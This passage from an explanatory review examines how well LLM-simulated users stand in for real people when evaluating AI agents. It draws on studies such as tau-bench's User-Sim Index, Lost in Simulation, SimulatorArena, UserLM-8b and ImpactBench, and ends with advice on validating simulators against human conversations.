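GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages, and people used them in 15.3% of theirs, so GPT-4o's politeness score is 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48. Another part of the index compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty. The last part compares the simulator's ratings of the agent with people's survey ratings.

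| | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 (best simulator) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| Task outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 |

Examples from the conversations help explain the scores. When the agent asked one customer for a name and postcode, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the person in eight. In an airline task, the agent brought up the wrong booking. The person replied "Wrong reservation" twice, but GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a trip between two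 other cities.

Zhou and colleagues describe this behaviour as an "easy mode" for the agent. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of real customers and up to 77.8% of simulated ones, and its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people. A company that relied on the 77.8% figure would be unprepared for customers who leave out details and lose patience.

The component scores are more useful than the overall index for choosing a simulator. GPT-4o had one of the least human writing styles, but its score for task outcomes was almost as high as the score from comparing one group of people with another. Someone who only wants to know how often the agent succeeds might reasonably prefer it to DeepSeek-V3.1. The behaviour scores are approximate because they rely on matching words and phrases. For example, the score for reacting to errors counts angry words even when the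 agent has done nothing wrong.

The human conversations may also be tidier than real ones, because a language model screened them for quality. In a trial, the model rejected 6 of the 40 conversations that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject the messiest ones, the true gap is larger.

Simulators were worse at judging the agent than at predicting its success rate. GPT-5.1 rated the agent more than a full step too high on a three-step scale of how human it seemed. The automatic database check wasn't a good substitute for people's opinions either. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. The check may still have been right, since a customer may not notice that the agent has returned the wrong item. But a company that wants both correct records and satisfied customers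 would have to measure them separately.

### Hard tasks and other kinds of English

Simulated customers can make some tasks harder for an agent than real people do, and others easier. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of the τ-bench retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. On tasks where the agent had failed all five runs with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39.0% of them.

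The way the researchers chose the tasks could partly explain the surprising result on the hardest ones. An agent that solves a task 31% of the time still has about a 16% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of these tasks may have looked harder than they were. The selection of tasks doesn't explain the fall from 60% to 39%, although there were only three tasks at each level of difficulty.

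The choice of simulator also affected the scores. The same agent's success rate on all 115 retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switched simulators between two tests could therefore see a nine-point improvement in an agent that hadn't changed.

Simulators also predicted results better for some people than for others. In the United States, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average error of the simulated success rates was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 18 to 34, the error was as large for Indian participants as for speakers of African American Vernacular English, at 18.9 points. An evaluator who checks a simulator only against Standard American English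 speakers may thus miss the failures that affect other customers most.

### Making simulators more human

Telling the simulator to behave more like a person made it a worse substitute when Zhou and colleagues tried it on 50 tasks with GPT-5-mini. They asked the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as they had hoped, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did and showed no more emotion than before. Its User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and it predicted the agent's success less accurately.

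Dou and colleagues had more success with detailed profiles of individual users. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with one of nine assistants to solve a maths problem or write a document, such as an email or blog post. The participants then rated the assistant. A simulator attempted the same task, and GPT-4o rated the assistant from the simulated conversation.

Without profiles, the simulated users were wordy and polite. In maths tutoring, their messages averaged about 90 words, compared with 16 for people. A profile could describe how the person wrote, gave feedback and asked for clarification. With the best profiles, the correlation between simulated and human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. For tutoring, a profile limited to the user's style of interaction worked better than a full one.

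The two results can both be right, because Zhou and colleagues gave every simulated customer the same general description of human behaviour, while Dou and colleagues used profiles of particular people. But GPT-4o had extracted those profiles from the same human conversations that the simulator was meant to match. A profile might record that a student asked for many clarifications, which could be a sign that the assistant explained things badly. Some of the improvement may come from such clues, which an evaluator wouldn't have when testing a new assistant without any human conversations.

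Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, instead trained a model to write like a user from the start. Their model, UserLM-8b, learned from 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. It learned to predict the user's next message, or the point at which the user left, from the conversation so far and a short summary of what the user wanted.

They argue that training a model to be a helpful assistant makes it bad at playing a user. In one test, the assistant said it didn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question and asked the user for it. GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in role 39% of the time and otherwise tried to answer, while UserLM-8b stayed in role 94% of the time. Larger assistant models were often no better at playing users than smaller ones, and Zhou and colleagues likewise found that stronger models were not reliably more realistic.

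The choice of simulator also had a large effect on scores here. On a set of maths and Python problems, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but they didn't have people attempt the same problems. UserLM-8b revealed less of the necessary information and often added demands, such as naming a function "rabbit". Real users do both, but the study doesn't show that they do so as often as UserLM-8b does.

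In the later τ-bench comparison, UserLM-8b scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, below GPT-4o, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. The agent being tested also succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulator's difficulty in following complicated instructions. This was a hard test for UserLM-8b, which had learned from short summaries of a user's goal, not from detailed roles like Mei Davis's. Still, a lower agent success rate is not evidence that a simulator is more realistic, since a confused simulator also lowers it.

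### Simulated conversations about harm and benefit

Evaluators also use simulated users to study how a model might affect the people who talk to it. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) collected 809 descriptions of good or bad behaviour from 26 benchmarks, on subjects such as mental health, learning and privacy. For each description, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Testing ten models on these scenarios produced 48,540 six-turn conversations.

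The simulated user has a personality, a reason for asking and a hidden aim of making the model fail. In one example, a learner can't decide between a design course and a programming course and asks the model to choose. At the third turn, the learner follows the scenario and mentions that the enrolment deadline is close. An LLM judge then decides whether the model still encouraged the learner to weigh the options.

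The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. In an earlier version of the paper, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that the best and worst models differed by 38.6 percentage points in avoiding harm but by only 15.9 in being helpful. Learning was the weakest area. One harmful behaviour on the list is completing a student's task without teaching anything. A student with a deadline might well find that useful, so a model's score can fall because it did what the user asked.

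When experts reviewed a sample of the conversations, their majority verdict agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the judge can recognise the behaviour in a transcript, but it doesn't show that real teenagers would write such messages or that the behaviour would change how much they learn. The experiment in which students built a game with an AI assistant came closer to measuring the effect on learning, because it tested what they understood afterwards.

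These simulated users were trying to cause a failure, so the 53.1% also doesn't estimate how often models avoid harm in everyday use. The simulated customers in τ-bench, by contrast, were usually too easy to deal with.

### Interaction without a user

Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use "interactive" in a different sense in *Interactive Benchmarks*. In one of their tests, a model reads a short, puzzling story and has to work out the hidden explanation. It has 20 rounds to ask yes-or-no questions or propose a solution, and a second model that knows the explanation replies. Without asking questions, none of the six models solved any of the 46 puzzles. When they could ask questions, the best model solved 30.4% and the worst 4.3%.

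Another of their tests looks more like ordinary work. The model has to build a web page from an incomplete description, and each round it asks one yes-or-no question about how its version differs from the target. All six models scored higher when they could ask questions, but the largest improvement was about four points, from 53.2 to 57.1.

Chatbots need to know what to ask, but the judge in these tests has a fixed target, answers every question and never gets tired. A customer who had to answer 20 questions about a web page might give up after five, even if the final page would have been perfect. Yue and colleagues deliberately left users out because they consider human preferences too subjective for measuring reasoning. Their scores measure how well a model gathers information, but not whether people would enjoy working with it.

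### When a simulator is good enough

A simulator can overestimate success rates and still rank two agents correctly. Suppose agent A succeeds with 64% of real customers and agent B with 60%. If both score 14 points higher with simulated customers, A still leads, 78% to 74%. But if B benefits more from polite customers who give every detail at once, it might reach 80% and appear better.

The two τ-bench studies can't show which of these happens, because people in each study talked to only one agent. *SimulatorArena* is better evidence, since Dou and colleagues compared simulated and human ratings of nine assistants. They then used their simulators to rank 18 assistants, including some that no participant had rated, such as GPT-5. The rankings of those unrated assistants are reliable only if the simulators work equally well with stronger models.

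Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents on many tasks with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard tasks. The evaluator should report whether the agents' ranking stays the same. At the prices in *SimulatorArena*, 1,000 simulated conversations about documents and 100 real ones would together cost about $750, while 1,000 real ones would cost $6,500. If the evaluator also uses human conversations to improve the simulator, they need to use different human conversations for the final check.

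Such a check justifies using the simulator only for the outcome that people confirmed. GPT-4o predicted fairly closely how often the τ-bench agent would succeed, but that is no reason to trust its prediction of whether customers would want to use the agent again. The check also applies only to similar tasks and users, and the evaluator should repeat it after changing the simulator or testing a very different agent.

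Showing that a fault exists requires less proof than measuring how common it is. If a simulated conversation shows an agent refunding the wrong item, a developer can read the transcript, confirm the mistake and fix it, even if no real customer would have phrased the request that way. Naous and colleagues see simulation as an efficient way to discover problems that affect many users, but they still want experts and particular groups of users involved in evaluations.
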